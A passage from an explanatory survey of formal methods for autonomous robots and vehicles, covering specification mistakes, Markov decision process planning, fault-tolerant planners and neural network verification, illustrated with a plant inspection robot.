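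Esterle and colleagues object that RSS checks a car against only one other road user at a time. The developers of RSS chose this deliberately. Each neighbouring road user gives the car an upper limit on its acceleration, and the car satisfies all the limits by obeying the lowest. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. This reasoning is convincing for collisions, but some traffic rules, such as taking turns where two lanes merge, concern at least three vehicles at once.

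Another complaint, made in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), is that RSS expresses its rules as equations of motion rather than in a logic, so nobody can derive their consequences formally. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this by describing RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix decisions with continuous motion, and proving that cars following one another do not collide. The proof does not cover sideways movement.

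The engineers' association IEEE (2022) issued a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April of that year. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must at least consider. According to the scope statement on the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321, suggests ways to find suitable values for the assumptions.

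An amendment, 2846a, adds more scenarios and road users. According to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the approved draft was already on sale and the formal version was due that summer, though the group's page still listed it as pending in late July. The eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, but not Mobileye or Intel. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should set the values, but regulators attend occasionally as observers.

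### Three wrong formulas

The RSS formula goes wrong when its assumptions don't hold. A formula can also be wrong from the start, and someone writing one for the inspection robot could make three common mistakes.

**A formula can hold for the wrong reason.** Suppose the developer writes □(obstacleDetected → stopped). A blind robot satisfies this formula without ever stopping, because it never detects an obstacle. Logicians say that the formula holds vacuously. Rozier's *Specification* (2016) describes automatic checks for this problem, which test whether some part of a formula makes no difference to the result. Such a check would expose the blind robot but would probably miss the robot with the oily lens, which detects trolleys too late. The specification needs a second formula that mentions the real obstacle, such as □(obstacleWithin3m → obstacleDetected). The robot cannot check this formula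 itself, because it has no information about obstacles it fails to detect, so the developer has to test it by placing trolleys at measured distances.

**It conflicts with another formula.** The robot must stop whenever a person is near, □(personNear → stopped), and must never stop in front of the emergency exit, □(atExit → ¬stopped). It has to pass the exit to photograph a gauge on the far side. If a worker steps in front of it at the exit, it has to break one of the two rules.

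Rozier recommends first checking whether each formula, its negation and the whole set are satisfiable. A formula or set is satisfiable if at least one trajectory makes it true. The robot's three requirements pass this test because on some patrols nobody comes near the exit. A stronger test, realisability, checks whether the robot can meet the requirements whatever its surroundings do, and the requirements fail it. Checking realisability takes much more computing time, which in the worst case grows as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length.

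Real laws contain such conflicts too. Esterle and colleagues found that German law gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, but also requires drivers to let cars in one at a time where a lane ends. Neither rule is an exception to the other, and after an accident courts often divide the blame.

A common remedy is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) mentions earlier work that ranked the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* puts avoiding a crash above keeping to the lane, as long as the swerve does not cause another crash. If the plant ranks stopping for people first, the robot may block the exit for as long as somebody stands beside it. During an evacuation that could be the worse outcome, so the managers might want the order to change when the fire alarm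 sounds.

**The formula may be missing.** Before anyone wrote □(innerShut ∨ outerShut), the robot could let solvent vapour into the corridor and still satisfy every formula in its specification, so a model checker would have reported success. Rozier describes coverage checks for finding parts of a system that no formula depends on. Such a check might show that no requirement mentioned the two doors, and an engineer might then ask why, but only if the model included the doors.

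### The bottleneck

Finding any of these three mistakes takes people time, and Rozier argues that specification is now the biggest bottleneck in applying formal methods to autonomous systems. In a study of an automated air traffic control system, her team needed over 100 person-hours to prepare the inputs for a model checker, which then ran for less than ten hours. A larger study, which compared many possible designs, needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation and about 135 hours of computing, for 1,620 checks of about five minutes each.

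These figures support a slightly broader claim than the one in Rozier's title, because the inputs included models of the system as well as its requirements. The figures come from specialists, so a team new to temporal logic would presumably take longer.

Requirements are hard to formalize partly because the documents that state them are seldom written with logic in mind. Rozier reports that some critical systems at NASA never had what a logician would call a formal set of requirements, and that some projects defined theirs only when testing began. Other documents mix descriptions of how a system works, how it should behave and why it complies with the rules, sometimes in one sentence.

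Software can extract specifications from existing programs or from records of their behaviour. This saves work, but it means the program is judged against what it already does. If the inspection robot's software always held both doors open, an extraction tool could report this as a rule. The method is also of little use before any code exists.

### Learning and drafting specifications

A specification can also be learned from demonstrations. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an underwater robot that should visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, without touching coral. The scientists supply records of earlier missions instead of writing the requirement down. An algorithm turns the records into an automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that accepts some sequences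 of events and rejects others. The algorithm merges states that appear to play the same role, so the automaton also accepts sequences that nobody demonstrated.

The algorithm can merge too much. If a technician steered the inspection robot in and out of the solvent room several times, the algorithm might combine part of an entry with part of an exit and accept a sequence in which both doors are open. Watanabe and colleagues prevent this by supplying safety rules and enforcing them throughout learning. They then treat the task as a game against the surroundings and compute a strategy that completes it however the fish move.

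They tested the method on mobile robots and robot arms, and report that the learned automata never contained unsafe behaviour and that the strategies always completed the task. The method guarantees the first result by design, so the experiments mainly confirm that the program works. "Unsafe" here means violating the rules supplied. A person still has to write the rule about the two doors, and the algorithm will not have it if everyone at the plant thinks it too obvious to mention.

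People also have to judge what the demonstrations mean. The automaton assigns a probability to each way of doing the task, and Watanabe and colleagues interpret a higher probability as a stronger preference. But if the technician always took the north corridor because cleaners were working in the south one, the robot would learn to prefer the north corridor even when both were free.

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, can draft formulas directly from prose. *TR2MTL* (2024) prompts a model with worked examples to translate traffic rules step by step into a temporal logic with time limits. Under one rule, drivers must not go so fast that they can no longer react to traffic restrictions. The translation turns this into a single condition that must always hold, that the car keeps to its "braking speed limit". This only codifies the rule, and somebody still has to work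 out what that speed is on a given road. The prompt also specifies that an operator without a stated time limit lasts until the end, so where the law gives no time limit, the formula contains a choice made by whoever wrote the prompt.

Zheng and colleagues want language models to propose specifications and find missing assumptions, but not to approve the specifications. They would check that each draft has correct syntax and consistent types, is satisfiable, links back to the original requirement, and agrees with the system's observed behaviour. Their paper is a research agenda and does not measure how many bad drafts these checks would catch.

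Some bad drafts could pass nearly all of them. Suppose the plant's rule says that after an alarm the robot must stay stopped until an operator releases it, and a language model drafts

□(alarm → (stopped U released)).

The formula is syntactically correct, satisfiable, and close to the wording of the rule, but "until" requires the release to happen, as in the example of the robot that waits for a door to open. A robot that stood still forever because no operator came would violate the formula, even though it had behaved exactly as intended. The correct version is □(alarm → (□stopped ∨ (stopped U released))). A shift manager who cannot read either formula could find the mistake if the tool displayed a few trajectories that the draft forbids, including one in which the robot waits and nobody comes.

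## What can be proved about a system that plans?

A formula such as □(innerShut ∨ outerShut) separates acceptable patrols from unacceptable ones, but a planner might still choose an unacceptable one. The Markov models used so far cannot show whether it will, because they include only the robot's failures and recoveries, which occur at fixed rates, and not its choices. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents those choices as actions. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

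A policy tells the robot what to do in each state, and may also take past states into account or choose between actions at random. Fixing the policy removes the choices and leaves an ordinary Markov model, which a model checker can analyse as before. *Synthesis of plans or policies for controlling dynamic systems* (2012) describes two common kinds of requirement on the resulting trajectories: safety properties, such as keeping a spacecraft's energy above a minimum, and reachability properties, which must hold at some step, such as a drone visiting a given area.

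### Every policy, or the best one

An engineer can ask whether every policy meets a requirement, or which policy meets it best. Suppose a shut door separates the inspection robot from its last gauge. If the robot waits a minute, the door opens and the robot photographs the gauge with probability 0.5, the door stays shut with probability 0.48, and the battery runs too low with probability 0.02. If the robot instead tries to squeeze through a gap beside the door, it photographs the gauge with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck.

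Value iteration computes the best achievable chance of getting the photograph:

1. Give the state "photograph taken" the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each state in which the robot still has a choice, and for each action, average the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
3. Make the largest of these averages the state's new value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change.

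In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′),

where V_k(s) is the best chance of success within k actions. At the door, V₁ is 0.9, because squeezing through (0.9) beats waiting (0.5). In the next round waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.932, so it becomes the better action. The values then rise through 0.947 and 0.955 towards 0.5/0.52, or 0.962. The robot should therefore squeeze through only if it has time for a single action, and otherwise wait.

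To find the worst policy, the engineer keeps the smallest average in step 3 instead of the largest. The value at the door then settles at 0.9. Every policy that keeps trying therefore meets a requirement of 0.9, some policies meet 0.95, and none meets 0.97. A result for every policy is especially useful because the developer can replace the planner's search algorithm without repeating the proof, provided that the available actions and their probabilities stay the same.

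The values can change little between rounds and still be far from their limit. A safer method adds a second calculation that bounds the true value from above, starting every state except the failures at 1. At the door this gives 0.98, 0.970 and 0.966, so after three rounds the true value must lie between 0.947 and 0.966. However, the upper values can get stuck at 1 if some action is certain to leave the robot where it is, because waiting forever then gets the same value as success. A model checker has to find such loops beforehand and treat them separately.

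### Turning a task into a goal

Value iteration needs a set of goal states, but whether the robot has finished a task usually depends on its past. Suppose it must photograph gauges A and B, in either order, without a collision. No single choice of turn works at the junction between them, because the robot should turn left if it still has to photograph A and right if it still has to photograph B.

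Software can translate the task formula into an automaton that records the robot's progress. The automaton here has five states: neither photograph, A only, B only, both, and collision. The software then combines the automaton with the MDP, so that each state of the new model is a pair, such as "at the junction, A only". Whenever the robot moves, the automaton updates based on the facts that are true in the robot's new state. The task is now to reach any pair containing "both", where the patrol ends, and value iteration can maximise the chance of doing so.

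The combined model can become very large. With 200 possible positions, the two-gauge task produces at most 1,000 pairs. If the robot may photograph all forty gauges in any order, the automaton has to distinguish 2⁴⁰ sets of photographs, which is more than a trillion. If the designer fixes the order, the automaton only has to count from 0 to 40 and record a collision, which gives at most 8,400 pairs. But then a robot that finds gauge 12 blocked cannot photograph gauge 13 in the meantime.

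Some tasks never end, such as returning to the dock again and again. For these, the model checker looks for groups of pairs in which the robot can remain for ever while repeatedly completing the task, and maximises the chance of reaching one. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists studies that used automata in related ways to control a team of wheeled robots and a driverless car in a city.

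### A choice between two routes

The inspection robot can reach a distant gauge by two routes. The short one passes a loading area, while the long one avoids it but runs through narrow corridors where the robot sometimes gets stuck. The plant's operators want as many successful patrols as possible, with a collision probability of at most 0.01.

| Policy | Success | Stuck | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
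| Always short | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Always long | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Short with probability 1/3 | 0.927 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

Let p be the probability of taking the short route. The collision probability is 0.02p + 0.005(1 − p), which stays within the cap if p is at most 1/3. Success becomes more likely as p grows, so the best policy is to take the short route with probability 1/3. In larger models, an engineer can solve for the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

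It is doubtful that the plant should accept this policy, because the cap holds only on average. On a third of patrols, the robot takes the short route, which its developers know has a collision risk of twice the cap. Taking the long route on other patrols does not make a worker in the loading area any safer on the patrols that take the short one. If the cap applied to each patrol, only the long route would be allowed. The robot could also achieve the same averages without randomness by taking the short route on every third patrol, and the plant could then warn people in the loading area beforehand.

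The policy also makes sense only if the managers weigh successful patrols against collisions at one particular rate. Switching from the long route to the short one adds 0.08 successes and 0.015 collisions per patrol, or about 5.3 successes for each extra collision. Managers who think a collision is worse than losing six successful patrols should always choose the long route, and those who think it is less bad than losing five should always choose the short one. Mixing the routes might suit a plant with a fixed budget for collision damage, but it is hard to defend where a collision could injure somebody.

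### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the short route's true collision probability is 0.05. The mixed policy then collides with probability 0.05/3 + 0.005 × 2/3 = 0.02, twice the cap, even though the original calculation was correct. Dixon (2020), in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, lists inaccurate models as a problem for all the verification techniques she discusses, because each relies on a model of the real world.

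One remedy is to give an interval for each uncertain probability. In each round of value iteration, the software uses the worst values the intervals allow, then picks the action with the best worst case. Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros (2007) show that planning with exact probabilities and planning with only a list of possible outcomes are two ends of a continuum, and use a more general kind of MDP to cover the cases in between.

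If the short route's collision probability could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.05, the robot may take that route only one time in nine. Its guaranteed success probability is then 0.906, hardly better than the 0.90 of the long route alone. If the long route's collision probability could also exceed 0.01, no mixture of the two routes would be guaranteed to meet the cap, and the robot would have to stay in its dock. The guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

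Finding out more before choosing may be a better remedy. Lussier and colleagues point out that a Markov decision process (MDP) assumes the robot knows exactly which state it is in. A partially observable MDP drops this assumption, so the policy has to depend on the probability of each state given the robot's observations.

Suppose the short route's collision probability of 0.02 is an average over patrols with and without steam. In winter, steam fills the loading area on one patrol in ten, and the collision probability is 0.155 with steam and 0.005 without it. The robot has a humidity sensor that is right nine times in ten, with or without steam. The probability that there is steam and the sensor reads "dry" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that there is no steam and it reads "dry" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After a "dry" reading, the probability of steam is therefore 0.01/0.82, or 0.012,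 and the short route's collision probability is 0.0068.

If the robot takes the short route after a dry reading and the long one otherwise, it succeeds on 97.6% of patrols and collides on 0.65%, assuming that steam does not affect the long route. This policy is safer and more productive than the random one, and it also meets the cap on each patrol, given the sensor reading. Longer missions are much harder to solve, because the robot has to update its estimate after every action and reading, and there are infinitely many possible estimates.

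Replanning takes less computation. The planner assumes that each action has a single outcome, searches for a plan, and searches again if something else happens. This can free a stuck robot but cannot undo an injury. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld note that the method can handle very large problems but handles subtle differences in probability poorly. Success is the most likely outcome on both of the robot's routes, so a planner that kept only the most likely outcome would always choose the short route, without accounting for the collisions.

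*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* presents CMAX, a method that changes the planning strategy during execution when the robot's movements differ from the model's predictions. The method can respond to a difference only after the robot has encountered it, which may be acceptable when a wheel slips but not when the robot collides with something.

### Planning for faults, and faults in planning

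Lussier and colleagues also apply their distinction between robustness and fault tolerance to bad decisions. Robustness techniques deal with unexpected changes and facts the robot cannot observe, while fault tolerance deals with faulty knowledge, shortcuts taken for speed, and mistakes in the design of the decision procedure. A wrong collision probability is a robustness problem if the loading area has become busier since somebody measured it, and a fault tolerance problem if a developer typed 0.02 instead of 0.05.

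A planner can allow for faults in the robot's equipment without knowing their exact probabilities. *Toward Probabilistic Uncertainty Models in Symbolic Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, 2004) separates each action's likely effect from its unlikely failures and looks for plans that still work after up to n faults. If the inspection robot makes forty moves and each fails independently with probability 0.01, a plan that tolerates one fault covers 93.9% of patrols, and a plan that tolerates two covers 99.3%. The 99.3% figure would be too optimistic if one cause, such as a wet floor, made several moves fail together.

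*Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* proposes planning for a limited number of faults, because allowing for every possible error greatly increases the number of states the system could reach and severely slows planning algorithms. The paper reports that this approach, combined with continued planning during execution, can come close to the best possible performance. In *Circumventing Robots’ Failures by Embracing Their Faults*, Witwicki and Mondada applied the general idea to real robots on a construction task. They found that including the robots' faults in the planning model let imprecise machines avoid catastrophic failures and complete intricate structures.

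Faults in the planner need a different remedy. A majority vote among triplicated processors can identify the faulty one, but comparing plans reveals little because two correct plans may have nothing in common. Powell and colleagues instead propose four checks in *Tolerance of Design Faults*. A timer detects a search that takes too long, an analyser tests the plan before execution, a detector reports actions that fail, and a goal checker confirms that the robot has achieved its goals.

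When a check finds an error, a simple coordinating program called FTplan switches to another planner with a different model of the task. If every planner fails in turn from the same starting state, FTplan alerts the operator so that the system can enter a safe state. Otherwise, it may return to a planner that failed earlier, because a correct plan can fail when it meets an unexpected obstacle, and a planner with a faulty model may still work well in situations that do not activate the fault.

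Powell and colleagues tested FTplan on a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, contact an orbiter at set times, and return to its starting point. They used two models, a mature one that described positions by coordinates and a new one that used named places. They introduced 28 faults, one at a time, into the mature model and compared a rover that used only this model with one that could switch to the other. Each fault took 48 runs, with three repetitions of each combination of four obstacle layouts and four missions. A run lasted about 20 minutes.

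The second planner reduced the proportion of failed missions by 41% in the three easier layouts, where missing a single goal counted as failure. With the hardest layout included, the reduction was 29%, partly because even a planner without faults often found no solution there. The rover with two planners and a fault still did worse than a rover with one correct model. The prototype had no plan analyser, so it detected a bad plan only when the plan failed, and by then some goals could be out of reach.

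*Fault tolerant planning*, an article on the same approach, concludes that the approach greatly improves reliability without a significant loss of performance. The rover experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because faults were injected into only one of its models. Two development teams may misunderstand a requirement in the same way. If neither team knew the rule about the solvent room, both planners could hold both doors open, and switching between them would not help.

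*Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) requires a plan to meet the mission's goals and to stay safe and executable under every behavior of the robot's equipment and surroundings that a detailed model allows. The paper gives two methods for finding such a plan. One merges the mission and the detailed model into a single planning problem. The other alternates between a planner, which proposes a plan, and a verification engine, which looks for an execution in which the plan fails. The paper proves that both methods are sound and complete, meaning that they return only plans that meet these requirements and find one if it exists.

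### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

Writing a planning system's decisions as an explicit program of beliefs, goals and plans also makes the system easier to verify. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "person near", and a goal is a condition the program is meant to achieve. A plan is a rule that determines what the system does, given its goals and beliefs. For example, if the goal is to reach gauge 7, and the beliefs include "corridor clear" but not "person near", the robot drives forward.

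A model checker can run such a program and, each time it reads the sensors, try every possible combination of readings. With ten yes-or-no readings, each decision has 1,024 cases. The checker looks for an execution that violates a formula such as

□(B personNear → ¬drive),

where B means "the program believes". Luckcuck and colleagues list studies that used AJPF, a model checker for programs of this kind, on a satellite, a rescue robot and a pilotless aircraft.

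If the checker tries every combination of sensor readings, the engineer doesn't need to model the plant. But some combinations are impossible, such as a door that is both open and shut, so the checker may report a violation that could never happen. If the engineer excludes these combinations, the proof depends on the assumption that the environment never produces them, and a broken door sensor that reports both states can invalidate it.

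A successful check proves that the program never decides to drive while it believes that a person is near. The robot could still hit a worker without violating the formula if oil on its lens made it believe that the corridor was clear. For the robot to stop in time, the recogniser has to add the correct belief, the program has to make the correct decision, and the brakes have to work.

Suppose the recogniser misses one person in 1,000 and the brakes fail in one encounter in 10,000. If model checking has ruled out wrong decisions, the robot fails to stop in at most 11 encounters in 10,000, even if the two kinds of failure are related. The proof removes wrong decisions as a source of failure, but most of the remaining risk comes from the recogniser. The proof also helps after an accident, because investigators can concentrate on the camera and the recogniser if the program's log contains no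 belief that a person was near.

### What researchers verify

Most research on verifying robots uses model checking. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers selected from 20,764 search results covering 2007 to 2024. Of these papers, 130 used model checking, 18 used theorem proving, 17 synthesized plans and 15 synthesized controllers. Ninety papers expressed requirements in ordinary temporal logic and 21 in probabilistic temporal logic. The typical analysis therefore determines whether a model could ever violate a requirement, rather than how likely a violation is.

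These numbers measure what researchers publish, not how dependable the resulting robots are. Azaiez and colleagues acknowledge that naming model checking and theorem proving in their search terms may have inflated the counts for both. They report a noticeable increase in synthesis and probabilistic verification since the 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the new search was broader and the earlier survey counted probabilistic and ordinary temporal logic together. Only 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to components based on techniques such as machine learning, though the yearly number has risen since 2018 and reached six in 2024. Controller synthesis was much more common in these 31 papers than in the rest.

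## What can be proved about a system that learns?

The rule that the robot must not drive while it believes a person is near can be written as a short formula because "person near" is already a belief in the program. To prove that the robot forms this belief whenever somebody is near, an engineer would need a formula that separates images containing a person from all other images, and nobody has one. Even a small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 numbers, and a person can appear in it at any size, in any posture, or half hidden behind a trolley. Developers train networks on examples because they cannot write such a formula.

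Some proofs concern the network alone and show, for example, that slight changes to an image do not change the network's output. Others concern the closed loop, in which the network's output moves the robot and the robot's movement changes the next image. A proof about the loop might establish that the robot never hits a wall. Proofs about the learning process give an upper bound on the probability that it produces a bad policy.

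### Small changes to an image

The usual requirement on an image classifier is local robustness. Let a be a test image that a person has labelled c, and let N(x) be the class that the network assigns to an image x. The network is locally robust around a if

for every x: if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then N(x) = c.

Here xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel. If colours run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255 and ε is 1/255, each value may move up or down by one step. The formula doesn't need to define a trolley, because a person has already decided that image a shows one. But engineers cannot check the formula by trying every image, since the number of allowed variations of a 52-by-52 image has more than 3,800 digits.

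A verifier calculates limits on the output for all these images at once. Most of the networks it handles consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1, two neurons and a score:

p = max(0, x − 0.5), q = max(0, 0.5 − x), y = 1 − p − q.

To prove that y is always at least 0.4, a verifier can proceed as follows:

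1. Bound each neuron. Both p and q lie between 0 and 0.5.
2. Bound the score. It is at least 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is too low to prove the requirement.
3. Split the inputs into two cases. If x ≤ 0.5, then p = 0 and y is at least 0.5. If x ≥ 0.5, then q = 0 and y is again at least 0.5.

The bound in step 2 is too low because p and q can never both be 0.5. Better verifiers get tighter bounds by using a pair of linear formulas to record how each neuron depends on the inputs, instead of recording only its smallest and largest values. If the bounds are still too loose, these verifiers have to split the problem into cases, and each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases.

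### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and scores each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Since the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can state what the network should do without defining anything in pixels. They could require, for example, that it always advise a turn when another aircraft is close ahead.

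A solver could check every combination of on and off neurons, but 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on earlier solvers. *Reluplex* (2017) presented a method that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), the method solves the linear equations for the weighted sums first and deals with the on-or-off conditions only when necessary, so it can often ignore many of them.

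The ACAS Xu networks, with ten requirements to check, became a standard test. Four requirements apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 cases. The original solver took seconds to days per case and did not finish some. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The tools proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

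Those 47 violations need not mean that aircraft would collide. A counterexample is a combination of inputs for which one network's scores break a requirement. The verifier does not analyse the closed loop, so it does not determine whether any flight leads to that combination or whether the next advisory would correct the mistake.

### What current verifiers can settle

Eleven teams entered the 2026 neural network verification competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample, though its results varied widely between problems.

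| Problem | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers, slight camera movement | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
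| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The overall success rate of 94% depends on which cases were chosen, so it doesn't estimate how often a developer would get an answer. Nearly a third of the cases concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without them the rate is 91%. The teams that proposed the problems also left out some cases because they were too easy and chose others because they were hard.

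Size alone no longer determines what a verifier can handle. The classifier with 138 million parameters is the largest image network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every case, although some cases allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, which use the same type of network as most language models, have fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers, yet more than a third of their cases remain unsettled. Their calculations include multiplications and exponentials, which are harder to bound than neurons that are either on or off.

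Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved local robustness with ε = 2/255 for 66.0% of the images. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%, so the true robust share could be as high as 72.6%. A network of the same design trained for ε = 8/255 classifies only 57.2% correctly, and robustness was proved for 35.5%.

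### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers are programs and have faults too. The competition organisers penalised the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner for one such answer. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a claimed proof, so they accept the claim unless another tool finds a counterexample.

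This matters most for the vision transformers, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and no other tool reported more than 123. The team that proposed the problem removed nearly all cases with known counterexamples, and warns that the remaining cases may not expose a faulty verifier. ACT also received ten penalties on other problems, so its extra 77 proofs need independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

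The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, received no penalties. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A good competition record is useful evidence, but it comes from testing, and proof was supposed to provide stronger evidence than testing.

A property proved of a neural network may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds each result, and different hardware or software may round differently. If a score clears its threshold by less than the rounding error, the network can meet a requirement in exact arithmetic and violate it in operation.

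### Robust around test images, unreliable in use

Suppose a verifier proved that the inspection robot's recogniser is locally robust around 10,000 test images with ε = 1/255. On patrol, the camera would almost certainly never produce an image that matches one of them to within one intensity level at every pixel. A change of light is enough to move every image outside the proved regions. The proof would then cover none of the robot's actual inputs, and the recogniser's failure rate in use could be anything from 0 to 1. Estimating that rate requires testing under real operating conditions.

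The regions can be extremely small. In the competition's indoor problem, a typical case covers a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre, which the inspection robot travels in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Oil on the lens changes the image much more than a movement of that size does.

Accuracy and robustness are also different properties. The two vision transformers classify only 60% and 62% of test images correctly. If a network misclassifies an image but is robust around it, it gives the wrong answer throughout the region around that image. A counterexample may need a pattern of tiny changes that no real camera would produce, so a network with many counterexamples could still have a low failure rate.

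One way to state a more meaningful requirement is to put a generator network in front of the original one, so that the inputs are distances instead of pixels. In another competition problem, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier then checks that the original network estimates the distance correctly for every combination of inputs within given ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 cases, finding counterexamples to 12. However, a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not cover the dirty lens if the generator never learned to draw oil mist.

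### From one answer to a whole journey

A closed-loop proof covers the robot's behaviour over time. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a network that controls a car and must keep a safe distance over some period. The standard method is reachability analysis, which tracks a set of possible states instead of a single trajectory. It starts with every possible initial state, bounds the network's commands for that set, computes every state that could follow, and repeats. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed.

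Suppose a network sets the inspection robot's speed as it approaches a gauge, where it should stop half a metre from the wall. Let d be the distance to the wall in metres. The network chooses a new speed every half second, and a verifier has proved that the speed is always within 0.1 metres per second of 0.4(d − 0.5). If the robot changes speed immediately, the distance half a second later, d′, satisfies

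0.8d + 0.05 ≤ d′ ≤ 0.8d + 0.15.

If the robot starts 2 to 2.2 metres from the wall, it is between 1.65 and 1.91 metres away after one step and between 1.37 and 1.68 metres away after two. The lower limit keeps falling towards 0.25 metres but never drops below it, because if the current distance d is at least 0.25, the next distance d′ is at least 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.25. The robot therefore never touches the wall.

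This last step needs only one inequality instead of a new set for every half second. A barrier certificate generalises the idea. It is a function of the state that never increases along any trajectory and has a higher value in every unsafe state than in any starting state. For the robot, max(0, 0.25 − d) works because it is zero at the start, cannot increase, and is 0.25 at the wall. According to Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, failing to find a certificate for a nonlinear system usually does not prove whether the system is safe or unsafe.

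The proof assumed that the robot's estimate of the distance d is exact. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 20 centimetres, the speed could be wrong by a further 0.08 metres per second, and the lower limit would fall from 25 centimetres to 5. With errors of 25 centimetres or more, the calculation could no longer rule out a collision. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) warns that in underwater vehicles small estimation errors can grow as they pass through planning and control, because each action changes what the sensors measure next.

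The control loop can sometimes be represented as a single network. One competition problem combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a learned certificate, which the verifier must check over the whole range of states. Three tools settled all 12 cases, finding a violation in six. These systems have only two to six state variables, far fewer than the pixels in an image.

### An underwater vehicle

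*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) applies closed-loop verification to an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline to inspect it for cracks. The task comes from a trustworthy autonomy programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A neural network trained by trial and error issues a steering command every two seconds, using estimates of the range and heading to the pipe.

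The researchers verified the network together with a simplified linear model fitted to the vehicle's behaviour. The model's state contains the vehicle's position, heading and speed, and four variables that came from the fitting. The model also includes a heading error that depends on the steering command, which approximates the delay in estimating the heading during a turn. Verification succeeded for certain combinations of heading and distance from the pipe, which the researchers recorded as an assumption of the proof.

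A detailed simulator stood in for the real vehicle in this study, and the proof applies to it only as far as the linear model describes it well. A sideways current could make the vehicle's motion differ from the model even if the vehicle started within the verified region. The researchers therefore combined the proof with monitors that estimate, while the vehicle is running, how likely it is that the assumptions hold.

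The sonar-guided vehicle that Farrell and colleagues describe comes from the same DARPA programme. Its developers verified its sonar networks and some aspects of the closed loop. To allow for uncertain surroundings, they repeat the reachability analysis during the mission, which keeps each prediction short.

### Perception as a table of errors

The sonar and camera networks are usually too complicated for a reachability analysis that starts from pixels. An alternative is to measure how often each network is wrong and treat the network as a random component in a Markov model. This is difficult because successive errors may be related.

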